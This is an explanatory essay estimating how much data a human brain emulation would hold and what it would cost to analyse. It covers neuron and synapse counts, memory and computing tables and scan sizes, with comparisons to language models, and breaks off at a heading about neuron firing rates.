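# How much data a human brain emulation would produce, and what it would cost to analyse, compared with frontier language models

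## What is counted in a brain and in a language model

A human brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of one person's brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic method, which is to scan a particular brain in fine detail and build from the scan a software model that behaves essentially as the original did. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to the contacts between individual nerve cells measures about one cubic millimetre. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts that at 0.00007% of the whole brain.

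Because an emulation would be a program, its operators could read any number in it at any moment, which no one can do with a living brain. But Sandberg and Bostrom thought that people might well build an emulation without understanding how the brain's parts produce intelligence or consciousness. On their account, the builders need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that carry it from one moment to the next. Anyone who wanted to know what an emulation remembered or intended, or whether it was a good copy, would have to work it out from the data. Although no such emulation exists, we can roughly estimate the size of that data and the cost of analysing it.

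Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the closest working comparison to a brain emulation. They too consist of numbers that their operators can read in full, and their developers built them without knowing in detail how those numbers produce the behaviour. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to find out. However, a synapse and a parameter are different sorts of thing, and scientists know the number of synapses in a brain far less precisely than the number of parameters in a model.

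### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "emulation" from "simulation", terms that many writers use interchangeably. A simulation, given the same inputs and starting conditions, matches the outputs of the system it models, by whatever means. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But the diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

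Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction into symbols. A system has a state x(t), which changes according to a rule f under inputs I, and a second rule g turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the state. Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding for brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny starting differences grow until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard would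 still drift away from its original, so nobody could check it by comparing the two number by number over a long run.

The amount of data depends heavily on the chosen level of detail, which is the size of the smallest biological parts that the emulation represents. These could be whole neurons, stretches of a neuron's branches, or individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as an emulation only if it covers nearly all the neurons, distinguishes their types, follows an accurate map of the connections between them (a connectome), and runs at the timescale of neural signalling. The model may treat each neuron as a point without shape. It is unknown whether meeting these minimum requirements would be enough for a faithful copy, and they regard this as a question for experiment.

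Neuroscientists also use "simulation" in a looser sense, for any computer run of a brain model, which is how large "brain simulations" get their name. Language models fit neither sense. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without copying the feathers and muscles of birds.

### The working parts

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends them along a fibre called an axon. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon. At a synapse, the junction between one neuron's axon and another neuron, the arriving spike usually releases a chemical that slightly raises the receiving neuron's voltage (an excitatory synapse) or lowers it (an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength, and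 many change strength with use, which most neuroscientists think is a large part of how brains learn.

A brain emulation stores state variables, such as each neuron's voltage. These are numbers that change as the emulation runs and are needed to compute the next moment. The program updates them once per time step, an interval of simulated time that is often between 0.1 and 1 millisecond.

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its parameters are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the list and some of the parameters, then adds that result to the list. This running list is called the residual stream. Every number the model computes along the way, in the stream or inside a layer, is an activation. A mixture-of-experts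 model uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token, so it has two parameter counts, a total and a much smaller active count. The unit of work for both kinds of system is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP per second measures computing speed.

Synapses correspond only roughly to a language model's parameters, and neurons' voltages only roughly to its activations. A modeller can describe a synapse with a single number for its strength or with a set of equations. Neuroscientists also call the constants in those equations "parameters", and Schons estimates that even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of them, and that a detailed one often has millions. An emulation also advances in simulated milliseconds, whereas a language model advances in tokens, which have no fixed duration. Developers know a language model's parameter count exactly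 because they choose it, but every count for the human brain is an estimate from samples of dead tissue.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"The data in a brain emulation" can mean at least four things, and they differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

| | In a brain emulation | In a language model | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed description | The connectome, plus any strengths and constants that do not change during a run | The parameters and the layout of the layers | The size of the system |
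| State at one instant | The current value of every state variable | The activations for the current token, plus stored results from earlier tokens | The size of the system and its level of detail; in a language model, also the length of the text |
| Activity trace | A stored record of chosen state variables over time | Saved activations for many tokens | The number of variables saved, how often, and for how long |
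| Analysis data | Labels, statistics, trained classifiers, results of experiments on the emulation | The same | The questions that researchers ask |

A network's description, state and trace can differ greatly in size. Suppose an invented network has 1,000 neurons, each receiving 1,000 synapses, with one voltage per neuron, one fixed strength per synapse and a time step of one millisecond. Its description contains a million strengths and a list of which neuron connects to which, while its state is only 1,000 voltages. Saving every voltage at every step produces a trace of a million numbers per simulated second. The trace is therefore as long as the list of strengths after one second and reaches 3.6 billion numbers after an hour. Saving only the spikes, at five per neuron per second, cuts this to 5,000 events a second. Computing how strongly each pair of neurons varies together then adds 499,500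 numbers, and repeating that for a hundred different time delays adds about 50 million.

Unlike the other three, the trace is optional while the system runs. An emulation overwrites its state at each step, so it could run for a simulated year and leave only its final state. The cost of running an emulation is therefore a separate question from the cost of recording the run.

The division between description and state also depends on how synapses are modelled. Zanichelli and colleagues note that modellers treat synapses either as fixed weights or as connections that strengthen or weaken according to their history of spikes. In the invented network, letting the strengths change moves a million numbers from the description to the state, which grows from 1,000 numbers to 1,001,000. A full trace then contains about a billion numbers per second. This problem seldom arises with current language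 models, because their parameters stay fixed while they run and only the activations change. A human emulation that could form new memories would presumably need synapses that change.

Analysis data has no natural upper limit. A common tool is the probe, a tiny classifier that researchers train to read one property from a system's internal activity, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A sparse autoencoder is a larger network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its parameters and its output for every token or time step add to the data to be stored.

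### How many neurons

For years, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, usually without a reference. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the published figures from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, before the literature settled on 100 billion in about 1991. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that when the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior colleagues about the count in 2007, most thought it was already known, but none could say where it came from.

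The older method was to count cells in thin slices of brain under a microscope and extrapolate to a whole region. Lent explains in IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have and why does this matter* that this gave highly inaccurate results because brain tissue is so uneven. He and Herculano-Houzel got around the problem with the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns the tissue into a uniform soup.

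To count the cells in a brain, a technician dissects it into its main parts and grinds each one in a salty detergent solution. As *All brains are made of this* describes, the detergent breaks the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole, floating in a known volume of liquid. Each nucleus stands for one cell. The technician mixes the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, stains them with a dye that binds to DNA, counts them in a small measured chamber under a microscope and scales up to the full volume. An antibody to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons, then shows what fraction came from neurons. Laboratories still use this method. *Microstructural alterations of human medial temporal lobe in dementia*, for instance, applies it to one region of the brain, with a coefficient of variation (the spread of the counts relative to their average) below 15% for total cells.

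The method may miss some neurons because, as Goriely points out, not every type makes NeuN. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* adds that dissolving the tissue either loses the position of cells within the layers of the cortex or risks biases between cell types.

Frederico Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel, Lent and colleagues published the first count of the cells in a whole human brain using this method in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (2009). They found an average of 86.1 billion neurons (standard deviation 8.1 billion) and 84.6 billion other cells. Most of the other cells are glia, which support the neurons. A faithful emulation may have to include them too.

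Herculano-Houzel puts 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that makes up a tenth of its mass. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part, has only 16 billion neurons, although it and the white matter beneath it make up 82% of the mass. The rest of the brain has about a billion. Emulating the cortex alone would leave out four fifths of the neurons.

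The average of 86 billion comes from four brains, all of men, who died at 50, 51, 54 and 71. The original paper gave the average, the spread and the extremes without the individual counts. Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, worked backwards from these to the four values: 78.82, 79.72, 90.30 and 95.40 billion. He then asked how well four values fix the average of the whole population. The standard 95% confidence interval for a mean is

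mean ± t* × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the sample, n its size and t* a factor that grows as samples shrink. For four brains t* is 3.182, which gives a margin of about 13 billion and an interval from 73 to 99 billion.

In the second dataset, Lent's group used the same technique to count the neurons in the brains of five women aged 71 to 84. The counts ranged from 62.1 to 72.1 billion, with an average of 67.3 billion. Goriely's interval for that average is 61 to 73 billion. All five counts are below the lowest count for the men.

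Goriely finds none of the possible explanations for the difference between the men's and women's neuron counts convincing. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against 1,291 for the women's. Scaling the women's average count in proportion would raise it to 78.6 billion, but among the five women, heavier brains did not contain more neurons. Age should matter little if, as researchers now believe, the cortex loses few neurons in normal ageing. The two laboratories may have made different systematic errors. Goriely concludes that science does not know the number of neurons in the human brain.

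Two specialists in counting cells replied. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure and stressed how hard post-mortem human work is, but recommended caution in how scientists use it. Christopher von Bartheld, as summarised in Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), conceded that no single number fits everyone and emphasised real biological variation. *The uniqueness of the human brain* provides independent support for wide variation. It compares three studies of the cortex alone, which found averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion neurons, with individuals in each study differing by 100% or more.

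Goriely seems right about the statistics, and 86.1 billion has at least one significant digit too many. The dispute hardly matters for estimating data volumes, because the top of Goriely's interval, 99 billion, is only 1.6 times the lowest count among the nine brains, 62 billion. Synapse counts are a much bigger problem for these estimates.

### How many synapses

No one has a comparable count for synapses. In a summary list of five species, Zanichelli and colleagues give the human brain about 86 billion neurons and mark its synapses "TBD". Two popular accounts both start from 86 billion neurons, but their synapse counts differ tenfold. Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives about 100 trillion (10^14), and Aberlin, in *Special Delivery*, gives a quadrillion (10^15).

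Much of the gap between synapse counts comes from how they are calculated. *Appropriate Scaffold Selection for CNS Tissue Engineering* repeats typical textbook figures of 100 billion neurons with 5,000 to 10,000 connections each, which gives 5 × 10^14 to 10^15 connections. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product, on the grounds that each synapse belongs to two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. With 86 billion neurons and the same connections per neuron, halving gives 2 to 4 × 10^14. Whether to halve depends on what the number per neuron includes, which writers who quote such numbers often do not say. If it includes only the synapses that a neuron receives, the product is already correct.

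A more direct method is to count every synapse in a small block of tissue and scale the count up by volume. The best human block comes from *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024). Surgeons had removed it from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut it into more than 5,000 slices about 34 nanometres thick, imaged each with an electron microscope and trained software to find the synapses. The software found 149.9 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres, along with about 16,000 neurons.

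The grey matter of the human cortex, where the cell bodies and most of the synapses lie, has a volume of roughly 500,000 cubic millimetres. Taking that figure as an assumption,

150 million per mm³ × 500,000 mm³ = 7.5 × 10^13

or about 8 × 10^13 synapses in the cortex.

The multiplication relies on one woman's temporal lobe being typical of every part of every human cortex. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found the sample normal under a light microscope, but they could not exclude subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or of the drugs that treat it. The block also contains some white matter, which has few synapses and lowers the density. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes neuron densities that differ between areas and layers of the cortex, the same variation that made the old neuron counts unreliable.

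The software's errors matter less, because correcting for them does not change the total's order of magnitude. Manual checks found that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones, and that about 3% of its detections were false. The published correction brings the total to 152.8 million synapses. A cruder correction, which removes the false detections and scales up for the missed ones, gives closer to 180 million.

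The density can be checked against the number of neurons in the same block. At 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, 500,000 cubic millimetres would contain 8 billion, half of the 16 billion counted in the cortex by the dissolving method. Shapson-Coe and colleagues note that their neuron density is about a third lower than earlier microscope work on human temporal cortex had suggested. So the block may be unusually sparse, or the assumed volume may be too small. Multiplying the block's ratio of synapses to neurons, about 9,300 to one, by 16 billion avoids both problems and gives 1.5 × 10^14 synapses for the cortex.

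*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre everywhere in the cortex, more than four times the density Shapson-Coe and colleagues found. Over the same volume, that gives 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues report 523 million detected synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex.

All of these block-based figures leave out the cerebellum and the deeper parts of the brain. Adding them easily brings the whole-brain total to 10^14 synapses, but 10^15 is harder to defend. Even with 3.3 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex, the rest of the brain would have to hold another 6.7 × 10^14. It weighs about 275 grams on Herculano-Houzel's figures, which corresponds to roughly 270,000 cubic millimetres, so it would need about 2.5 billion synapses per cubic millimetre, nearly four times the highest value above.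 The 10^15 figure probably comes from multiplying all 86 billion neurons by several thousand connections each, a number that fits cortical neurons, although most neurons are in the cerebellum. I would treat 10^15 as a ceiling rather than as an equally likely alternative to 10^14, though nobody has counted well enough to rule it out.

Estimates of memory or data rates for a whole brain can use a single figure for the number of neurons, but they have to be calculated with both the low and high figures for the number of synapses.

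| Count | Working value | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, whole brain | 8.6 × 10^10 | 6 to 10 × 10^10 | Nine dissolved brains, with the intervals of Goriely |
| Neurons, cerebellum | 6.9 × 10^10 | Not well known | Herculano-Houzel |
| Neurons, cerebral cortex | 1.6 × 10^10 | 1 to 2 × 10^10 | Herculano-Houzel; averages in *The uniqueness of the human brain* |
| Synapses, cerebral cortex | 8 × 10^13 | 0.7 to 3.3 × 10^14 | Density from Shapson-Coe and colleagues and an assumed 500,000 mm³; upper end from *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* |
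| Synapses, whole brain | 10^14 to 10^15 | The same, with the lower half likelier | Calculation only; no direct count |

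## Calculated memory and computing demand of a running emulation

A computer running an emulation has to keep the brain's wiring and current state in fast memory and update the state at every time step. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the memory and computing speed this would take for a human brain at different levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues made similar calculations in 2025 for two models of neurons and synapses. Neither team measured these requirements on a machine, and both warn that they are very uncertain. The memory figure matters most for analysing an emulation, because it is roughly the amount of data there would be to read at a single instant.

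### The 2008 tables

Sandberg and Bostrom used two multiplications:

memory = entities × bytes per entity

computing speed = entities × FLOP per entity per time step × time steps per second

An entity is whatever the emulation tracks at the chosen level of detail. It could be a connection between two neurons, the concentration of one chemical, or a compartment, which is a short stretch of a neuron that the model treats as having a single voltage. A byte is eight bits, enough to store one of 256 values. The levels adapt a list that John Fiala proposed at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. These are the main rows, with the totals that Sandberg and Bostrom printed:

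| Level of detail | Entities | Bytes each | Memory (bytes) | FLOP each per step | Steps per second | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 5 | 5 × 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 8 | 8 × 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments with 10 variables each | 1 per variable | 10^16 | 10^3 per compartment | 10^4 | 10^22 |
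| Metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 1 | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 1 | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 1 | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 1 | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 | 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

A spiking network would therefore need 8 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes, or a million gigabytes). An electrophysiological model, which also includes the currents through ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane that produce its voltage, would need 10 petabytes. Tracking a hundred metabolites, the small molecules of a cell's chemistry, in each of 10^16 compartments would take 10^18 bytes, or one exabyte.

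The computing figures for the chemical levels are probably too high. They are based on 1,000 operations to update one concentration, which is the number used in the electrophysiology row for a whole compartment with ten variables. They also assume that every concentration is updated 10,000 times a second, although the amount of a protein in a cell usually changes over minutes or hours. Updating the protein concentrations once a second would cut the computing figure in the protein row from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP per second. The memory would stay at 10^19 bytes, because the program would still have to store every concentration.

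An emulated brain would also need a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a full body simulation would need around 10^14 FLOP per second and a convincing virtual environment several times that. Together, these are less than a thousandth of the computing demand in the spiking row.

### Checking the spiking and electrical rows

The spiking row contains an arithmetic error. Its factors of 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed total. The row also uses the highest plausible number of synapses. With 10^14 synapses, the memory falls tenfold to 0.8 petabytes and the computing speed is 10^18, which matches the printed total.

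Sandberg and Bostrom divide the 8 bytes per connection into a 4-byte address, which identifies the neuron at the other end, and four state variables of one byte each. A 4-byte address can distinguish only 2^32 neurons, about 4.3 billion. Distinguishing 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, because 2^36 is about 69 billion and 2^37 is about 137 billion. Rounded up to whole bytes, the address needs 5 bytes, so each connection needs 9 bytes and the total rises by an eighth.

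Shorter addresses would still work if each only had to identify a neuron within one part of the brain. A program could divide the brain into 32 blocks of about 2.7 billion neurons and sort each neuron's connections by block. It would then write the block number once for each group of connections, and four bytes would be enough to identify a neuron within the block.

Storing each state variable in one byte is harder to justify. The time step in the electrophysiology row is 0.1 milliseconds, so a variable that decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds loses about 1% of its value in each step. On a scale from 0 to 255, any value below 50 would lose less than half a unit per step. Ordinary rounding would leave that value unchanged, and the variable would stop decaying. Zanichelli and colleagues instead assume 32 bits (4 bytes) per state variable, which raises the memory requirement in the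 electrophysiology row to 40 petabytes.

That row also leaves out the addresses of the connections, which would add several petabytes if there are 10^15 connections. It assumes very fine detail, since 10^15 compartments across 10^11 neurons is 10,000 per neuron, or about one per synapse. Its computing figure depends on an ambiguous entry in the table, which lists 1,000 operations "per ms per compartment". Taken literally, this gives 10^21 FLOP per second. The printed 10^22 is correct only if each of the ten steps in a millisecond takes 1,000 operations.

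### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated the demands of two specific models. The simple one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which have a single state variable, the voltage V. It follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

where I is the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, V_rest the resting voltage and τ the time that V takes to drift back towards rest. When V reaches a threshold, the program registers a spike and resets the voltage. Each synapse produces a current that rises and then fades after a spike, along a fixed curve known as an alpha function.

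The more complex model has five compartments per neuron, so the voltage in a dendrite can differ from that in the cell body. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the voltage and how far the sodium and potassium channels have opened. Simulating one compartment for a millisecond takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP, compared with 4 to 40 for an integrate-and-fire neuron. The synapses in this scenario have short-term plasticity. Each is modelled as having a limited supply of transmitter. Every spike uses a share of the supply, which then refills, so spikes in quick succession can have less and less effect.

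Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would take about 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and 10^19 FLOP per second. The memory figure agrees with their estimate for the mouse, which works out at 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

Most of this memory holds synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay whose author made its estimates with the help of a language model, assumes 1.7 × 10^14 synapses. At that count, 1 to 3 petabytes is between 6 and 18 bytes per synapse, or roughly two to four 32-bit numbers. The essay also allows about 100 bits per synapse to record which neurons it connects, its strength, its type and its place on the dendrite, which gives some 2 petabytes for the whole brain. The 2025 memory figure covers only state variables, so recording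 which neurons each synapse connects would take additional memory.

| Stored for each synapse | Bytes | Total for 10^14 synapses | Total for 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-byte address and four 1-byte variables (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 8 | 0.8 petabytes | 8 petabytes |
| 5-byte address and four 1-byte variables | 9 | 0.9 petabytes | 9 petabytes |
| Structural description of 100 bits (*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*) | 12.5 | 1.3 petabytes | 12.5 petabytes |
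| 5-byte address and four 4-byte variables | 21 | 2.1 petabytes | 21 petabytes |

The total memory varies by a factor of ten with the assumed number of synapses, but by less than a factor of three with the choice of format. For an emulation at this level of detail, a few petabytes is a reasonable estimate and 20 petabytes is a cautious one.

The computing figure, 10^19 FLOP per second, is a thousandth of the figure in the 2008 electrophysiology row, mainly because it is based on five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations, but they report that highly detailed models might need hundreds. A rate of 10^19 FLOP per second allows about six operations per synapse per step, given 1.7 × 10^14 synapses and 10,000 steps per second.

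### Moving the data

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing speed would be a harder requirement to meet than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips to be the main bottlenecks. They report that every two years peak computing speed has grown about threefold, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of the links 1.4-fold. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP per second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. It is 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading machine of 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

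Schons estimates that even a human brain simulation with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, and that these would spend most of their time moving data. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20,000 of them hold 1.6 petabytes. Both estimates therefore roughly match the number of chips needed just to store the emulation's state.

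To run at the speed of a living brain, an emulation that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds has to read its entire state of 1 to 3 petabytes 10,000 times a second, or 1 to 3 × 10^19 bytes per second. An H100 reads a little over 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so 20,000 of them read about 7 × 10^16. Unless the program could avoid most of this reading, the emulation would run a few hundred times slower than a living brain, even if the arithmetic took no time. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019), which analysed the performance of brain-tissue simulations, similarly found that for all the types of neuron model it covered, memory bandwidth and network delays between processors become severe bottlenecks as the number of neurons grows.

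### Updating only when spikes occur

Most of those updates do very little. Recordings from human cortex and hippocampus often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes per neuron per second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At two spikes a second, a synapse receives a signal in only two of its 10,000 time steps each second. In the others, its variables decay along a known curve. An event-driven program updates the synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating how far the variables have decayed since the last spike and adding the effect of the new one. Each update takes more computation, but there are thousands of times fewer of them.

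The team estimates that this would reduce the computing demand by several orders of magnitude, even in the five-compartment scenario, but its own figures suggest a smaller reduction there. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously and are hard to treat in this way, so the program would still have to update them at every step. The team's estimates for the mouse go up to about 4 million FLOP per second for each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, even if the synapses needed no computing at all. The reduction from 10^19 is therefore at most about thirtyfold. It could be larger in the simple scenario, whose neurons need much less computing.

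The method also loses some of its advantage in dense networks that fire rapidly, because the program has to manage a huge number of simultaneous events. It greatly reduces how often the computer reads each synapse, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, since the values must still be there when a spike arrives. It would also complicate analysis slightly, because a synapse's stored value is out of date between spikes, and anyone who wanted the value at a particular moment would have to calculate the decay first.

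### What the two scenarios leave out

Neither scenario includes long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapse strength. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the emulations therefore could not form new memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares them to a language model with frozen parameters and suggests they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not much longer.

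Adding this plasticity need not change the scale of the problem. Storing one extra 32-bit variable for each of 1.7 × 10^14 synapses takes about 0.7 petabytes. A rule that depends on several slowly changing quantities would need several such variables, and might double the memory. Many of these quantities change over minutes or hours, so a program could update them rarely.

The scenarios also omit glia and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole populations of neurons respond. Storing one dopamine level for each cubic millimetre of brain would take about 1.2 million numbers, a negligible amount. But there are also hundreds of neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins, and their concentrations may matter at a much finer scale. Tracking a hundred of them separately around every synapse would add 1.7 × 10^16 variables, or 68 petabytes at 32 bits each,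 many times the memory of either scenario. Nobody has settled how many variables each glial cell would need.

Before running the emulation, its builders would also have to adjust the constants in the equations until the model's behaviour matched biological measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computing but found too little published evidence to estimate how much.

### The scan is much larger than the emulation

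The scan from which the emulation came would be far bigger than the emulation itself. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Dividing it into voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 20 nanometres wide gives

1.2 × 10^24 nm³ ÷ 8,000 nm³ = 1.5 × 10^20 voxels

or 150 exabytes at one byte each. Twenty nanometres is roughly the sideways resolution that researchers have achieved in mouse cortex with LICONN, a method that swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses.

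Finer scans produce more data. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would produce about 1.7 × 10^21 bytes, or 1.7 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for 10-nanometre voxels at two bytes each. On the report's website, they give 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, which matches one byte per voxel. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for the world's digital storage in 2025.

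Hardly any of the scan data would be needed to analyse the emulation. The images show dead tissue, so they don't record neural activity. Software uses them to trace the neurons, find the synapses and estimate their properties, and the emulation runs on the resulting description. A 2-petabyte structural description would be about 800,000 times smaller than a 1.7-zettabyte scan. To find out why an emulated neuron fired, a researcher would consult its inputs and state variables, which are all in the emulation.

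There are still good reasons to archive the images. Tracing software makes mistakes that people can correct only by checking the images. Scanning also destroys the brain, so if scientists later found that some neglected structure affected how synapses work, the images might be the only remaining record of it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that early projects will need to preserve enough raw data to show structures inside cells, such as the small sacs that hold neurotransmitter. They cite a compression method that shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the later reconstruction, which would reduce 1.7 zettabytes to about 13 exabytes.

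### Which level of detail is necessary

At the 2007 workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants on the level of detail that an emulation would need. Most answers fell between the level of spiking networks and that of metabolites. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that early emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes, although mature ones could mostly work at the spiking or electrical level. Fiala argued that an emulation would need at least a spiking network to capture an individual brain, and would probably need metabolites or something finer to fully capture the effects of ion channels, chemical messengers and the randomness of synapses.

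This small poll, taken almost twenty years ago, left a wide range of possible levels of detail. Going from the spiking network to the metabolites raises the memory required about a hundredfold, from 8 petabytes to an exabyte, and the computing speed required at least a millionfold. Uncertainty about the level of detail needed therefore affects the estimate of computing speed much more than the estimate of memory.

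The disagreement is about whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour can be predicted without modelling the small-scale details. Physicists can predict a laser's light from a few large-scale quantities because the details of individual atoms average out. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small scale makes wrong predictions. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has some level below which the details average out, and they accept that emulation would be infeasible if it had none. They also mention experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision. These suggest that the behaviour of individual neurons does not always average out, though they reveal little about individual molecules.

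Drugs provide some evidence that an emulation would need finer detail. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that benzodiazepines impair memory formation and that sleep loss disrupts memory consolidation, both through molecular processes. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The essay concludes that moment-to-moment electrical signalling is fairly robust, but that the rules by which synapses change are sensitive to chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might remain coherent but gradually develop a different personality, like someone on long-term medication.

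This is a good argument that the builders would need to understand the molecules, but it does not show that the emulation would have to track them. If biologists could work out how a synapse's molecules determine changes in its strength, they might be able to summarise the result in a few variables, much as the Hodgkin-Huxley equations summarise thousands of ion channels. Memory would then stay in the petabytes. If the history of particular proteins at each synapse mattered, the summary would fail and the figures for the chemical levels would apply.

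*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as the human brain. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough. That is one ten-thousandth of the 2025 estimate for an emulation, but it cannot show how much detail an emulation needs, because matching the brain's performance is not the same as emulating it.

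Nobody has settled how much detail an emulation needs, because the necessary test does not yet exist. Scientists would have to build a very detailed model of a whole brain, confirm that it behaves like the original, and then remove one kind of detail at a time until it stopped doing so. At present, a model that behaves wrongly might lack something essential or just have the wrong values for its constants. Different sets of constants can also produce the same recorded activity, so a good match does not prove that the model's internal workings are right. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, for which researchers could collect the wiring, molecules and activity from the same animal. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings so far cover roughly half of them at once.

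## Calculated data rates for recording an emulated brain's activity

An emulation's data rate can vary more than a millionfold, depending on which variables its operators save and how often. The figures below are calculated for 86 billion neurons, per second of simulated time. An emulation running a hundred times slower than a living brain would write data a hundred times more slowly, but each simulated hour would still take up the same disk space.

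The cheapest useful record is a list of spikes, and its size depends on how often neurons fire.

### How often neurons fire

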